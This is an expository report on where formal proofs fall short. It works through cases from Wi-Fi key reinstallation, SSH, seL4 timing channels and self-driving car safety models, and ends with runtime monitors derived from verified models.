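Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures in 2017 but argued only informally that they would work. The IEEE, which maintains the standard, adopted a slightly different countermeasure. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found new variants of the attack that bypassed both. Some of these exploited a power-saving feature that lets a client sleep.

Cremers and colleagues then built a model detailed enough to include the attacks. They used Tamarin, a program that takes a protocol and a property and, if it finishes, returns either a proof or a trace that breaks the property. Their model covers the four-way handshake, the separate group-key handshake, sleep mode and traffic encryption, with any number of devices and sessions. In the model, installing a session key sets its packet counter to zero.

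They also weakened the assumption that the ciphers are perfect. In the model, if two different messages are sent under the same key and packet number, the attacker learns the key. This is an over-approximation, since the damage in practice is less severe. It also lets the model capture the harm from reusing a number, because reuse now violates the secrecy of the key, a property the model can express. They made similar choices elsewhere. For example, each connection in the model has its own queue of outgoing messages, although a real device may have a single queue for all of them. This simplification doesn't hide attacks, because any attack that works with a single queue also works with separate ones.

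Without countermeasures, the key-reinstallation attacks are possible in the model. Two patches suggested by Vanhoef and Piessens are enough to prevent them. A client must not reset the counter of a key that is already installed, and it must delete the group key before going to sleep. Cremers and colleagues proved that, with these patches, the long-term secret, the session key and the group keys stay secret, and the four-way handshake provides authentication. These results hold even if the attacker has the long-term secrets of some other clients, except that the group keys are safe only if no client's secret has leaked. The analysis needed about 70 lemmas. Tamarin proved most of them automatically in around two hours, and spent nearly all of that time on two lemmas which state that the devices never reuse a packet number.

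This result is much stronger than the one from 2005, but the paper lists several things its model leaves out: side channels (leaks through physical effects such as timing), the rest of the Wi-Fi standard, and mistakes in particular products. The last group includes a flaw called Kr00k, which made some Wi-Fi chips keep encrypting and sending messages after a client had been disconnected, contrary to expected behaviour. *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by the formal-methods company Galois, had warned that real implementations may not match the specifications used in proofs.

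The most telling gap is that an attacker may be able to replay old broadcasts to a client that reinstalls a group key. Cremers and colleagues neither proved such a replay impossible in the patched protocol nor found a way to do it. They note that it would not violate any of the properties they proved, and the 2005 proof survived the 2017 attack for the same reason. They also assume that a single connection never runs the two kinds of handshake at once. They believe the standard intends this, but a proof about the model cannot confirm it. *Segment-Based Formal Verification of WiFi Fragmentation and Power Save Mode*, a 2023 paper, covers further parts of the standard.

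### Half a packet

SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, had a similar problem. In 2004 Mihir Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre published an analysis of how SSH encrypts data and proved several modified versions secure against an attacker who can submit their own ciphertexts. In their model, the receiver decrypts one complete ciphertext at a time and returns either the contents or a single error symbol.

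*Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) pointed out that a real SSH server could not work as modeled. The length of each packet was itself encrypted in the packet's first block, so the server had to decrypt that block to learn how much more data to expect. An attacker who delivered the data in fragments could learn something about the contents from how the server reacted. The model could not represent this attack because it had no packet length and no way to deliver part of a ciphertext.

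Against OpenSSH, the most common implementation, the attack recovered 14 bits of an encrypted block with probability 2⁻¹⁴ (about 1 in 16,000) and 32 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁸ (about 1 in 260,000). Each attempt broke the connection. On an unmodified server, Albrecht and colleagues recovered 14 bits several times but never 32 in the time they had. The practical danger was therefore modest, but the damage to the proof was more serious, because one of the versions that Bellare and his co-authors had proved secure would have been at least as vulnerable as ordinary SSH. Unlike the Wi-Fi proof, this one had promised the property that the attack broke, the secrecy of the contents, so the failure was in its coverage.

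Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, extended the model to allow fragments and proved security for a version of SSH that encrypts in counter mode. They say the 2009 attacks "partially invalidate" the earlier analysis. Counter mode is safe only if the counter never repeats under one key, and Wi-Fi clients were breaking this well-known requirement.

### Was the 2005 model careless?

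One could reasonably object that a careful author would have put key installation into the Wi-Fi model from the start. The danger of reusing a packet number was well known, and the standard mentions installing keys. Its 2016 edition even has a diagram in which a client that has already installed its keys returns to the installing step when the third message arrives again. However, a 2016 edition cannot show what text the authors had available in 2005.

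Checking which other proof establishes each assumption in the encryption proof would probably also have revealed the missing event. No proof established that packet numbers never repeat. Someone who noticed this and asked what can change the packet counter would have found that installing a key does.

But the people who wrote the proof had considered interrupted handshakes. Changhua He (2004) had already examined the handshake with Murphi, a program that searches a model's possible states. *Security Analysis and Improvements for IEEE 802.11i*, which he wrote with John Mitchell, described a new way to block the handshake and analysed how the protocol recovers from failures. They seem to have asked whether an interruption could expose a key or stop the connection, but not what it did to a key already in use.

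Other experts missed the attack too. In March 2017, months before it became public, Brzuska and Jacobsen published *A Modular Security Analysis of EAP and IEEE 802.11*, an independent analysis using a different method of proof. Cremers and colleagues write that no analysis before theirs, by any method, was detailed enough to capture the attack. Vanhoef himself had relied on the handshake proof. In his December 2017 talk, *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse*, he recalls being asked at his doctoral defence in July 2016 whether WPA2 was really secure. He answered that it seemed so, as there had been no attacks in 14 years and it was "proven secure". He then asks what happens if a program calls `ic_set_key`, a function that installs a key, a second time. That question came from reading code, a level of detail that the handshake proof had left out.

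The events of 2018 are stronger evidence against the charge of carelessness. By then everyone involved knew that key installation mattered, yet Vanhoef and Piessens's own countermeasures failed because of sleep mode, which looks irrelevant to security. The check on assumptions would have identified the missing counter but could not have listed everything that might affect it.

A more detailed model also takes more effort to analyse. Mitchell's (2009) slides on the research programme behind the 2005 proof set the goal of eventually having "proofs of some kind" for all the major network security protocols, but listed full formal proofs in that decade as a non-goal. Tamarin's developers first presented it in 2012. A model as detailed as the one from 2020 would have been very hard to analyse in 2005, so the researchers had to leave out a great deal, and they had no reliable way to tell which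 omissions were safe.

The more recent *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties* (Singh et al., 2020) addresses the choice of detail directly. It models known attacks in Tamarin and compares them with the properties the standard requires, to find out whether implementations violate those properties or the properties are too weak. This tests the harm premise, but only against attacks already found.

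*What a Mesh* (2026) examines SAE, the authentication protocol in WPA2's successor, WPA3. The standard describes SAE both as an exchange of messages and as a state machine inside each device, and earlier verification had concentrated on the messages. The paper analyzes both levels and proposes patches to the standard. It models them separately, with different tools, so it might still miss an attack that depends on how they interact. The first choice of tool for the message level was Tamarin, which handles the relevant algebra well, but the software that translates such models for Tamarin could not process this one. The replacement tool lacks some of Tamarin's algebraic equations, so the analysis could also miss an attack that relies on them.

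*Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) applies reinforcement learning, or machine learning by trial and error, to proofs in Tamarin. If proofs take less work, analysts can keep more of a protocol in the model instead of guessing which parts matter. They still have much of Wi-Fi left to cover, since the 70 lemmas of 2020 covered a handful of mechanisms from a standard of more than three thousand pages.

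## A missing state variable: the seL4 kernel and processor timing

An operating system's kernel controls the machine and keeps programs out of each other's memory. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that provides only the most basic services, such as dividing up memory and processor time, and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. Its developers have proved that it can stop one program from learning another's secrets, but the proof leaves out how long anything takes. They knew about this gap and disclosed it, whereas nobody had noticed the one in the Wi-Fi handshake proof.

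### What the proofs establish

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) used the proof checker Isabelle to prove that seL4's C code refines an abstract specification, a much simpler description of what the kernel should do. Refinement means that the specification permits every behaviour of the code. The specification is therefore an over-approximation of the code, so any safety property of the specification also holds for the code.

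But the specification may not match what programmers expect. Sison (2026) reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody has yet proved that the specification agrees with the descriptions of system calls (requests from programs to the kernel) in seL4's reference manual. Proofs for a few calls are nearly complete.

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, then proved that the kernel can enforce confidentiality. An administrator divides the programs into partitions and decides which partitions may send information to which others. The proof assumes that every program is malicious, knows the kernel's code and may make any system call.

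The central condition compares two machine states, s and t, that look the same to a partition p and to the scheduler, which chooses which partition runs. If the running partition may send information to p, suppose that s and t also look the same to the running partition. Then, after one step from each, the new states must still look the same to p. So if another partition holds a password and may not send information to p, changing the password never affects what p can observe.

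Secrecy is not a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because a leak shows up only when one compares two traces. Secrecy therefore may not carry over from a larger set of traces to a smaller one, as safety does. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison et al., 2023) gives the example of a specification that lets a random-number function return any integer. A function that returns the value of a secret variable meets this specification. Nondeterminism in a specification makes a safety proof more cautious, but it can hide a leak in a secrecy proof.

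Murray and colleagues responded by removing from the specification every free choice whose outcome a program could see. Each of these choices pointed to a possible leak, and some of the leaks surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel destroys an object when someone deletes the last capability (access token) for it. A program could therefore delete its own capability and find out whether another partition still held one. The proof now requires the administrator to keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary, so no program can delete the last one.

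### The published assumptions

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on which the results depend. In brief, they are:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions.
- Caches and the buffer that speeds up address translation do not affect the kernel's behaviour, provided the assembly code manages them correctly.
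- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or do not misbehave.
- The developers have correctly identified all the conditions under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. The proof checker does not force this list to be complete, so users have to trust the developers.
- For the confidentiality proof only, the hardware model captures every channel through which information can flow.

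The page says of the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case." The proof covers storage channels, in which one program leaves information where another can read it, but not timing channels, in which the information is in how long something takes.

The foundation argues that assumptions "are not limitations or problems", because checking a short list takes much less work than checking thousands of lines of code. This argument is reasonable for the start-up code, which somebody can review or verify, but less convincing for an assumption that the developers know to be false.

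### How a delay carries a secret

Memory is slow compared with a processor, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in small, fast stores called caches. Programs that take turns on a processor usually share its caches. Suppose the kernel forbids a program with access to a secret, the Trojan, from passing it to another program, the spy. The Trojan can still send the secret through a shared cache, without either program touching the other's memory. The spy first fills the cache with its own data. To send a 1, the Trojan then reads enough of its own memory to push the spy's data out; to send a 0, it does nothing. On its next turn, the spy reads its data again and times the reads, which are slow if the Trojan sent a 1.

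Processors also use speculative execution. When a program reaches a branch whose condition the processor has not yet worked out, the processor predicts the outcome from past branches and continues executing. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but data it fetched in the meantime may stay in the cache.

The state in Murray and colleagues' model includes registers, memory and some machine settings such as interrupt masks, but not the contents of the cache, so two machines that differ only in their caches have the same modelled state. The Trojan's signal therefore changes no modelled variable and begins as an unregistered harm. But the spy can write what it has learned into its own memory, which is in the model. Murray and colleagues assumed that a program's behaviour depends only on the registers and memory it can read. A spy that acts on a measured delay breaks this assumption,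 so the coverage premise fails too.

In January 2018, researchers made public two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that exploit traces left by discarded instructions. In Meltdown, a program tries to read kernel memory it has no right to access. The processor eventually blocks the read, but on vulnerable chips later instructions have already used the forbidden value to choose which location to load into the cache. The attacker then times reads to find out which location was loaded. In Spectre, the attacker trains the processor's predictions so that a victim program speculatively runs past its own checks and leaves a similar trace. In both cases the registers and memory end up as the processor's manual specifies. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) notes that nearly every modern processor from the major manufacturers was vulnerable.

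### What declaring the gap achieved

The two attacks did not contradict seL4's proof, because the theorem left out timing. Five years earlier, Murray and colleagues had written that timing channels through shared caches "certainly exist" in seL4. Readers of the paper therefore knew that they needed separate protection against timing attacks, and researchers knew what a stronger proof would have to add.

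Declaring the gap did not show how serious it was, though. Murray and colleagues argued that ordinary hardware could not fully prevent timing leaks and that the best option was to slow them as much as each use required. A buyer in 2013 might have accepted the risk because most of these leaks need a Trojan inside the partition that holds the secret. Spectre made it much harder to justify ignoring the same exclusion because, as Buckley and colleagues point out, it builds a Trojan out of innocent code.

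A broad assumption can also cover gaps that nobody has noticed. Murray and colleagues imagine someone adapting seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads, and forgetting to make the kernel clear them when it switches partitions. One program could then use them to pass messages to another, and the proof might still hold. This wouldn't refute the theorem, because the theorem assumes that the hardware matches the model. But someone checking that assumption would discover it was false only if they thought to look for such registers.

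### Time protection

In *Time Protection*, Ge and colleagues (2018) argued that operating systems should prevent timing leaks as routinely as they protect memory. They built a version of seL4 that divides the larger caches, outside the processor core, between security domains (groups of programs that the kernel must isolate from each other). The physical address of data determines where these caches store it, so the kernel can give each domain memory that uses a separate part of them. The kernel cannot divide the smaller stores inside the core this way, so it resets them whenever it switches domains.

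The reset can itself leak information, because it takes longer when the processor must first write changes in the cache back to memory. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time, late enough for the slowest possible switch, before starting the next domain. Each domain also gets its own copy of most of the kernel, because the kernel's instructions would otherwise leave traces in shared parts of the cache.

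These measures worked well but not perfectly, because the x86 and Arm processors that Ge and colleagues tested contained predictors that no available instruction could fully reset. Wistoff and others later added a suitable instruction, `fence.t`, to an open-source RISC-V processor core, which increased the hardware by 0.4 per cent. The instruction resets every register in the core that is not explicitly part of the state that programs are meant to see, so a designer who adds a new predictor does not have to add it to a list of components to clear.

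### A proof about components without names

Manufacturers leave the details of caches and predictors unspecified so that they can change them. Even if the details were public, a full model would be far too complicated to reason about. Buckley and colleagues therefore added only three things to the seL4 model: state that the kernel can reset, state that it can partition, and a clock.

To see how their proof works, suppose that domain A holds a secret k and domain B, the spy, runs next. Write the hidden state as (f, a, b, t), where f is the resettable state, a and b are the two domains' shares of the partitioned state, and t is the time. While A runs, the secret may affect everything except b:

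(f, a, b, t) → (f(k), a(k), b, t(k)).

The reset then replaces f(k) with a fixed value f₀, and the wait replaces t(k) with a fixed time T:

(f(k), a(k), b, t(k)) → (f₀, a(k), b, T).

B can observe f₀, b and T, none of which depends on k, but it cannot observe a(k). This simplified description leaves out a small amount of kernel data that all domains share, which the full model handles separately.

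The proof has to show that A's activity left b unchanged, but it doesn't have to show how that activity changed f, a or t. To show that b is unchanged, Buckley and colleagues use the set of addresses that the kernel might touch on A's behalf. The set can be larger than necessary, for instance by including a whole table when the kernel reads only one entry. As long as the set stays within A's share of memory, the proof covers every sequence of reads, writes and cache operations on those addresses.

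The one restriction is that, while B runs, the order in which the hardware carries out B's accesses may depend only on hidden state that B can observe. Otherwise, the model would allow hardware that reads a(k) and reveals the secret by reordering B's accesses. The model has to limit what the random-number function can depend on for the same reason.

The proof can therefore cover components that nobody has named, such as an unknown predictor in the core, provided `fence.t` resets them. In the same way, a steel plate in the tank's inlet pipe limits the flow whatever happens upstream. If a component responds to something other than memory accesses, someone has to extend the model to include it, but they don't have to describe how it works if a reset clears it completely.

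The hardware must meet a contract under which a reset clears everything in the core, the larger caches stay divided, and every switch finishes within a known time. The contract also limits what the duration of each operation may depend on. For example, the time needed to reset the core may depend only on state inside the core. The model covers a single core running one thread at a time. It leaves out memory controllers, the connections between cores, and physical signals such as temperature, power use and sound.

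This repair shifts the exclusion and narrows it. The 2013 model had no variable for hidden processor state. The 2023 model includes that state only if a reset or a partition controls it, and the chips Ge and colleagues tested had state that neither could control. For someone with access to a processor's design, checking whether a reset or a partition controls all of its state is easier than listing every way one program might delay another.

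Work on the proof also exposed a weakness in the earlier repair. Ge and colleagues had tried to put shared kernel data into a known cache state by reading all of it at every switch. Buckley and colleagues realised that this works only if one knows the rule for what the cache discards, which manufacturers rarely disclose. Later tests by Varun Sethu, reported in the seL4 Summit talk *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026), supported them. Sethu tested the same technique on memory shared between domains. Information still leaked when the shared area contained more blocks of data than fit in one set, a small subdivision of the cache, because the cache discarded blocks in an effectively random order.

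Buckley and colleagues also ran an experiment on the RISC-V processor. A Trojan either made a particular system call or did nothing, and a spy timed the same call. When the two shared a kernel, the measured capacity of the channel was 9.6 thousandths of a bit. Sampling error alone could produce 0.1 thousandths, and the measured capacity fell to that level when each had its own copy of the kernel. This suggests that the protection closed the channel they tested, but only the proof is meant to cover untested channels.

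### An unfinished proof

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) predicted that time protection could be proved for any hardware that kept the contract. Seven years later, the proof for seL4 is still incomplete. Buckley and colleagues proved that secrets do not leak through the modelled hidden state if the kernel touches only addresses in the running domain's share of memory, it switches domains correctly, and the rest of its confidentiality proof holds. They had not yet proved that seL4 meets the condition about addresses, and in November 2025 Liang reported that this proof still did not exist.

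The main difficulty was the size of seL4's existing proofs, which run to well over a million lines. Buckley and colleagues' method recorded every address the kernel touched, so even reading memory now changed the model's state. Hundreds of proofs relied on reads leaving that state unchanged. According to Sison's talk, more than 685 proofs were still broken after the team had repaired others.

The team has since switched to fixing the permitted addresses in advance and trying to prove that the kernel's references never point outside them. In September 2026 it was still working on the proof for the abstract specification, with the C code to follow. Liang had tried the method for the C code on a small part of the kernel. The first function took about five person-weeks and the second about one, although much of the difference came from learning the tools. He left some harder cases for later.

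The hardware is further along. The RISC-V platform Cheshire now has `fence.t` and a larger cache that the kernel can divide and clear one part at a time. But in September the developers were still adding the fixed wait for clearing a part. The wait must also be long enough for the slowest possible switch, which can only be determined by analysing the kernel's running time. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) describes parts of such an analysis as still in progress, including reliable figures for how long each instruction takes.

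### Attacks on real vehicles

Despite these gaps, seL4 has done well against expert attackers. The best-known evidence comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Its test vehicles included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. Kevin Hartnett described the tests in *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Quanta Magazine, 2016). Professional attackers easily took control of the original helicopter. Engineers then replaced important parts of its software, and the attackers got six weeks with the new version. They started with access to part of its computer system, which is more than a real enemy could expect, but they could not break out of that part or disrupt the helicopter's operation.

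*Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a 2018 article by Gerwin Klein and five co-authors, describes a later flight test. In February 2017 the helicopter flew itself around hills near a Boeing site in Arizona with a safety pilot on board. In flight, malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance attacked the main mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safe operation of the aircraft, and the pilot never touched the controls.

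Nobody had to predict what the camera software would do, because it could affect the rest of the computer only through the kernel, and seL4's proofs cover every sequence of system calls. The tests therefore support the claim that a proof can cover attacks nobody has listed. They are also some evidence that the assumptions about hardware and devices held on this aircraft.

The attacks on the helicopter provide little evidence about timing, because the attackers were trying to seize or disrupt it, not to extract secrets from it. Preventing this depends on integrity, meaning that programs cannot change what they have no right to change, and the seL4 Foundation's false assumption about information channels affects only confidentiality. The comparison with the original helicopter also cannot show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. When the engineers installed the verified kernel,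 they also separated software that had previously run together, which would have made an attack harder even on an unverified kernel.

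## Bounds on other road users: automated driving and checks made while driving

seL4 confines programs to a fixed set of system calls, but other road users have no such interface. The driver ahead of a self-driving car may brake, swerve, reverse or lose a load. To prove anything about a car in traffic, engineers have to assume limits on how badly others drive. Since some drivers will exceed those limits, engineers have also written programs that check during the journey whether the assumptions still hold.

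### A provably safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from steering into it, and that it can avoid such positions only by staying parked. RSS therefore guarantees only that the car never causes a collision. The researchers turned the legal duty of care into mathematical rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. They preferred proof to road testing because showing a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

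The simplest rule covers two cars in a single lane. Let v be the rear car's speed and u the front car's. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond when the front car brakes, and in that time it may still be accelerating at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at B at most. The minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. The rear car travels vρ + ½aρ² while responding and (v + aρ)²/(2b) while braking, and the front car travels u²/(2B) before it stops.

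Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it accelerates at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.25 metres before it begins to brake, reaching 21 m/s, and another 55.1 metres before it stops. The front car stops after 25 metres, so the rear car needs a gap of 40.4 metres.

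If the gap becomes smaller than d, the rear car must make the "proper response", which is to accelerate no harder than a for ρ seconds and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, provided that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. They have a separate rule for cars moving towards each other. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later used KeYmaera X, a proof checker for systems that combine software with physical motion, to prove that this rule prevents collisions between cars travelling in the same direction. The proof holds regardless of what made the front driver brake, such as a dog, a phone or a heart attack.

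Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the original formula mistakenly compares only the places where the two cars stop. A rear car with better brakes could hit the front car before stopping, even if its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. If we swap the braking figures in the example, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the rear car needs 1.9 metres because it gains on the front car while responding. The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, but the stated result omits this condition. Koopman and colleagues added a formula for the missing case. They could find and correct this error by mathematics alone, unlike the problems that follow.

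### Exceeded bounds and events with no term

If a boulder falls onto the road and the front car stops dead against it, the front car's stopping distance becomes zero and the rear car needs a gap of 65.4 metres. If the rear car was following at 40.4 metres, it hits the front car at about 14 m/s (51 km/h).

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than B, "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident". An infinite B would cover the boulder, but the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set a reasonable value. Unlike the tank's inflow bound, which was a claim about a pump, B is partly a convention about what drivers may assume of each other. A regulator could reasonably keep B at 8 m/s² knowing that some cars brake harder,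 but the proof would not guarantee the safety of a passenger behind such a car.

If ice cuts the rear car's own braking from 4 m/s² to 1 m/s², the safe distance rises to 205.8 metres. Koopman and colleagues did a similar calculation for two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with the front car braking at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²). The rear car needs a gap of 40.5 metres if it can brake at 0.6 g, but 695 metres if ice limits it to 0.05 g. Other drivers are unlikely to tolerate gaps of that size on a dry summer's day, so a single worst case for all weather is impractical.

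The formula has terms for braking, even if their values are wrong, but it has none for some other events. If a crate falls off the lorry ahead, the formula still gives the safe distance to the lorry, not the crate. Koopman and colleagues mention a case in which the front car swerves to reveal a much slower vehicle. If it swerves 15 metres short of a stalled van, the rear car has about 60 metres to stop and needs 65.4. The formula has no term for a different vehicle suddenly becoming the one in front. The full RSS model adds rules for sideways movement, junctions and hidden areas, but it describes a lane as a smooth curve with a width, so a lane across a collapsed bridge can have the same description as one across an intact bridge.

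Koopman and colleagues propose dividing changing road conditions into small regions, such as "dry, flat road" or "icy hill", and proving a safe distance for each. The car then has to recognise which region it is in. They suggest combining sensor readings with prior expectations, so that the car allows for ice near a bridge in freezing weather, or for a child when a ball rolls into the street. They admit that this may look like "just shuffling uncertainty around". The method moves the exclusion from the braking figures to the choice of region, which seems to be an improvement. An engineer can test how often a car mistakes ice for dry road, while a single braking figure for all conditions is either wrong on ice or useless on a dry road. The proofs still cover only regions that somebody has defined, but the car can make a cautious stop when it recognises that it has left them all.

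### Every lawful movement of everyone else

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) uses a different method, set-based prediction, which calculates everywhere that other road users could be over the next few seconds. According to Pek, Koschi and Althoff in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, the car has to do this while driving because there are far too many possible situations to check in advance. They count four variables for each surrounding vehicle, three for each lane and eight for the car itself. With ten vehicles, five lanes and only 20 possible values per variable, there are about 10⁸² distinct situations. This number depends on the choice of variables and does not include differences in the type of road user.

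The software starts from each road user's measured position and speed, with a margin for measurement error. It calculates the reachable set, which contains every state the road user could be in after a given time. A vehicle doing 20 m/s that can speed up or slow down at up to 8 m/s² will have moved between 16 and 24 metres after one second, and between 24 and 56 metres after two. The software also calculates the space the self-driving car may occupy, including errors in following its planned path. The path is safe if this space never overlaps the space others may occupy at the same moment.

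The sets grow quickly and would soon block the whole road, so the software verifies only a short stretch of the intended route followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder. While the car drives that stretch, the software looks for another stretch and manoeuvre. If it finds none, the car carries out the manoeuvre it already has. This works like the invariant in the tank proof, because the car starts with a fail-safe manoeuvre and each step either replaces it or carries it out.

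To keep the sets small enough, Pek and colleagues assume that other vehicles obey traffic rules against reversing in their lane or entering a lane meant for oncoming traffic, and that they stop accelerating at a set speed. If a vehicle violates one of these assumptions, the software drops that assumption for that vehicle only. The car can therefore respond to an oncoming driver who crosses into its lane without treating every oncoming driver as a potential wrong-way driver.

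However, the software verified the stored fail-safe manoeuvre while the dropped assumption was still in force. If an oncoming lorry crosses into the path of that manoeuvre, the car needs a new one that avoids the larger set of positions the lorry could now occupy. The proof does not guarantee that one exists, because it covers only lawful movement. After a violation, the method is still a sensible way to look for an escape, but it provides a proof again only if it finds one.

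The physical limits need checking too. In their two test scenarios, Pek and colleagues limited pedestrians' acceleration to 0.6 m/s². At that rate, someone standing on the kerb would take more than two seconds to reach an ordinary walking speed of 1.4 m/s, so a child who suddenly runs into the road exceeds the bound. *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2021) makes the general objection that limits on other people's physical capabilities may be too conservative in some cases and unrepresentative in others.

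The two scenarios were a motorway from a public benchmark and a city street recorded by BMW. A longer paper by Pek, Althoff and two colleagues followed in 2020. According to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020), the software looked three to six seconds ahead, and the researchers tested it in simulations built from data they collected while driving in Munich. Althoff reported that the software prevented accidents, brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies, and did not make it drive any worse. The group also ran more than a hundred tests with a BMW 7-series. Across the group's tests and simulations, the car made only safe manoeuvres, even when the planning program did not account for other road users at all.

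This is good evidence that a small verified program can keep a car with an unreliable planner safe without making it too cautious to drive. It is weaker evidence for the bounds, because road users in ordinary traffic rarely move in ways that would exceed them.

*SanDRA* (2025) uses the same approach with a large language model making the driving decisions. The software checks these decisions against set-based predictions and always keeps a fail-safe solution, so the decisions do not have to be reliable. But the predictions include only legally feasible behaviour and the uncertainties the designers modelled, so the guarantee has the same limits as before.

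Cars also have to allow for road users they cannot see. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) extended the method to hidden obstacles, but a planner that assumes a vehicle in every hidden spot will often be too cautious. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) uses earlier observations to reduce the number of hypothetical vehicles. It keeps only those that could have stayed out of sight the whole time, given the road map and how vehicles of their class can move, then searches for the worst they could do. The set of vehicles it considers therefore depends on the map. If the map omits a farm track, the search could leave out a tractor about to emerge from it.

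### A pedestrian away from a crossing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself with a human operator on board killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash shows what can happen when a deployed system lacks a category it needs, though it does not refute a formal proof of safety, because the car's software had none. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its report on the crash in 2019.

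The car was travelling at about 70 km/h when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to predict that she was walking into the car's path. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for another second, a delay Uber had added to avoid false alarms. The operator had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

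At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in less than three seconds, so the sensors had detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. The data included her positions throughout. The software lost the important information when it sorted its measurements into categories, none of which covered someone walking across the road there.

Uber's design and the Munich method both make assumptions about lawful behaviour. The Munich software drops such an assumption when it detects a violation, but Uber's could not do this for a kind of pedestrian its design left out. However, Pek and colleagues choose a road user's limits from a database according to its type, so a wrong classification could give their software the wrong limits too. They could guard against this by using limits wide enough for every type the object might be, but the car would then drive more cautiously.

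Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. The missing information, like Wi-Fi's packet counter, is easy to identify after the failure.

### Deriving a monitor from the proof

One response to doubtful assumptions is to have the car check them as it drives. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a common arrangement called the simplex architecture. An advanced program normally drives the car, while a second program checks whether the gap satisfies the RSS formula. If it doesn't, the second program hands control to a simpler one that makes the proper response. This protects against mistakes by the advanced program, but it doesn't check whether the formula's braking figures are right. In this report, a runtime monitor is a program that checks whether measurements still fit the model. Some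 proposals for making advanced AI provably safe also depend on such monitors.

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex, a method that derives the monitor from the verified model. Let α be one cycle of the model, consisting of the controller's decision and the physical motion that follows. The safety proof shows [α]S, meaning that the safety condition S holds after every run of α. The monitor takes two successive measurements, x and x⁺, and checks ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺), meaning that at least one run of α leads from x to x⁺. For example, if x grows at the rate x² + x in the model, a change from 2 to 3 is possible, but a fall from 2 to 1 is not.

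A car cannot search through all possible runs while driving. ModelPlex therefore uses proof in advance to replace "at least one run" with simple arithmetic. For the water tank, the question is whether some inflow between 0 and 2 litres a second could have produced the new reading. If x is the level at one reading and x⁺ the level a second later, the monitor needs to check only that

x ≤ x⁺ ≤ x + 2 with the drain shut, and x − 3 ≤ x⁺ ≤ x − 1 with it open,

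and that the controller opened the drain if and only if x was 90 or more.

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) presents ModelPlex as a rigorous way to transfer a proof about a model to a real machine. ModelPlex's monitor checks part of the coverage premise from the earlier argument. Engineers no longer have to assume that the model fits the whole journey, because the monitor shows whether the measurements have fitted it so far. They have to assume only that the system will keep fitting the model until the next measurement. But the monitor reads the model's own variables, so it doesn't support the harm premise, that a course of events which satisfies the proved property is harmless.

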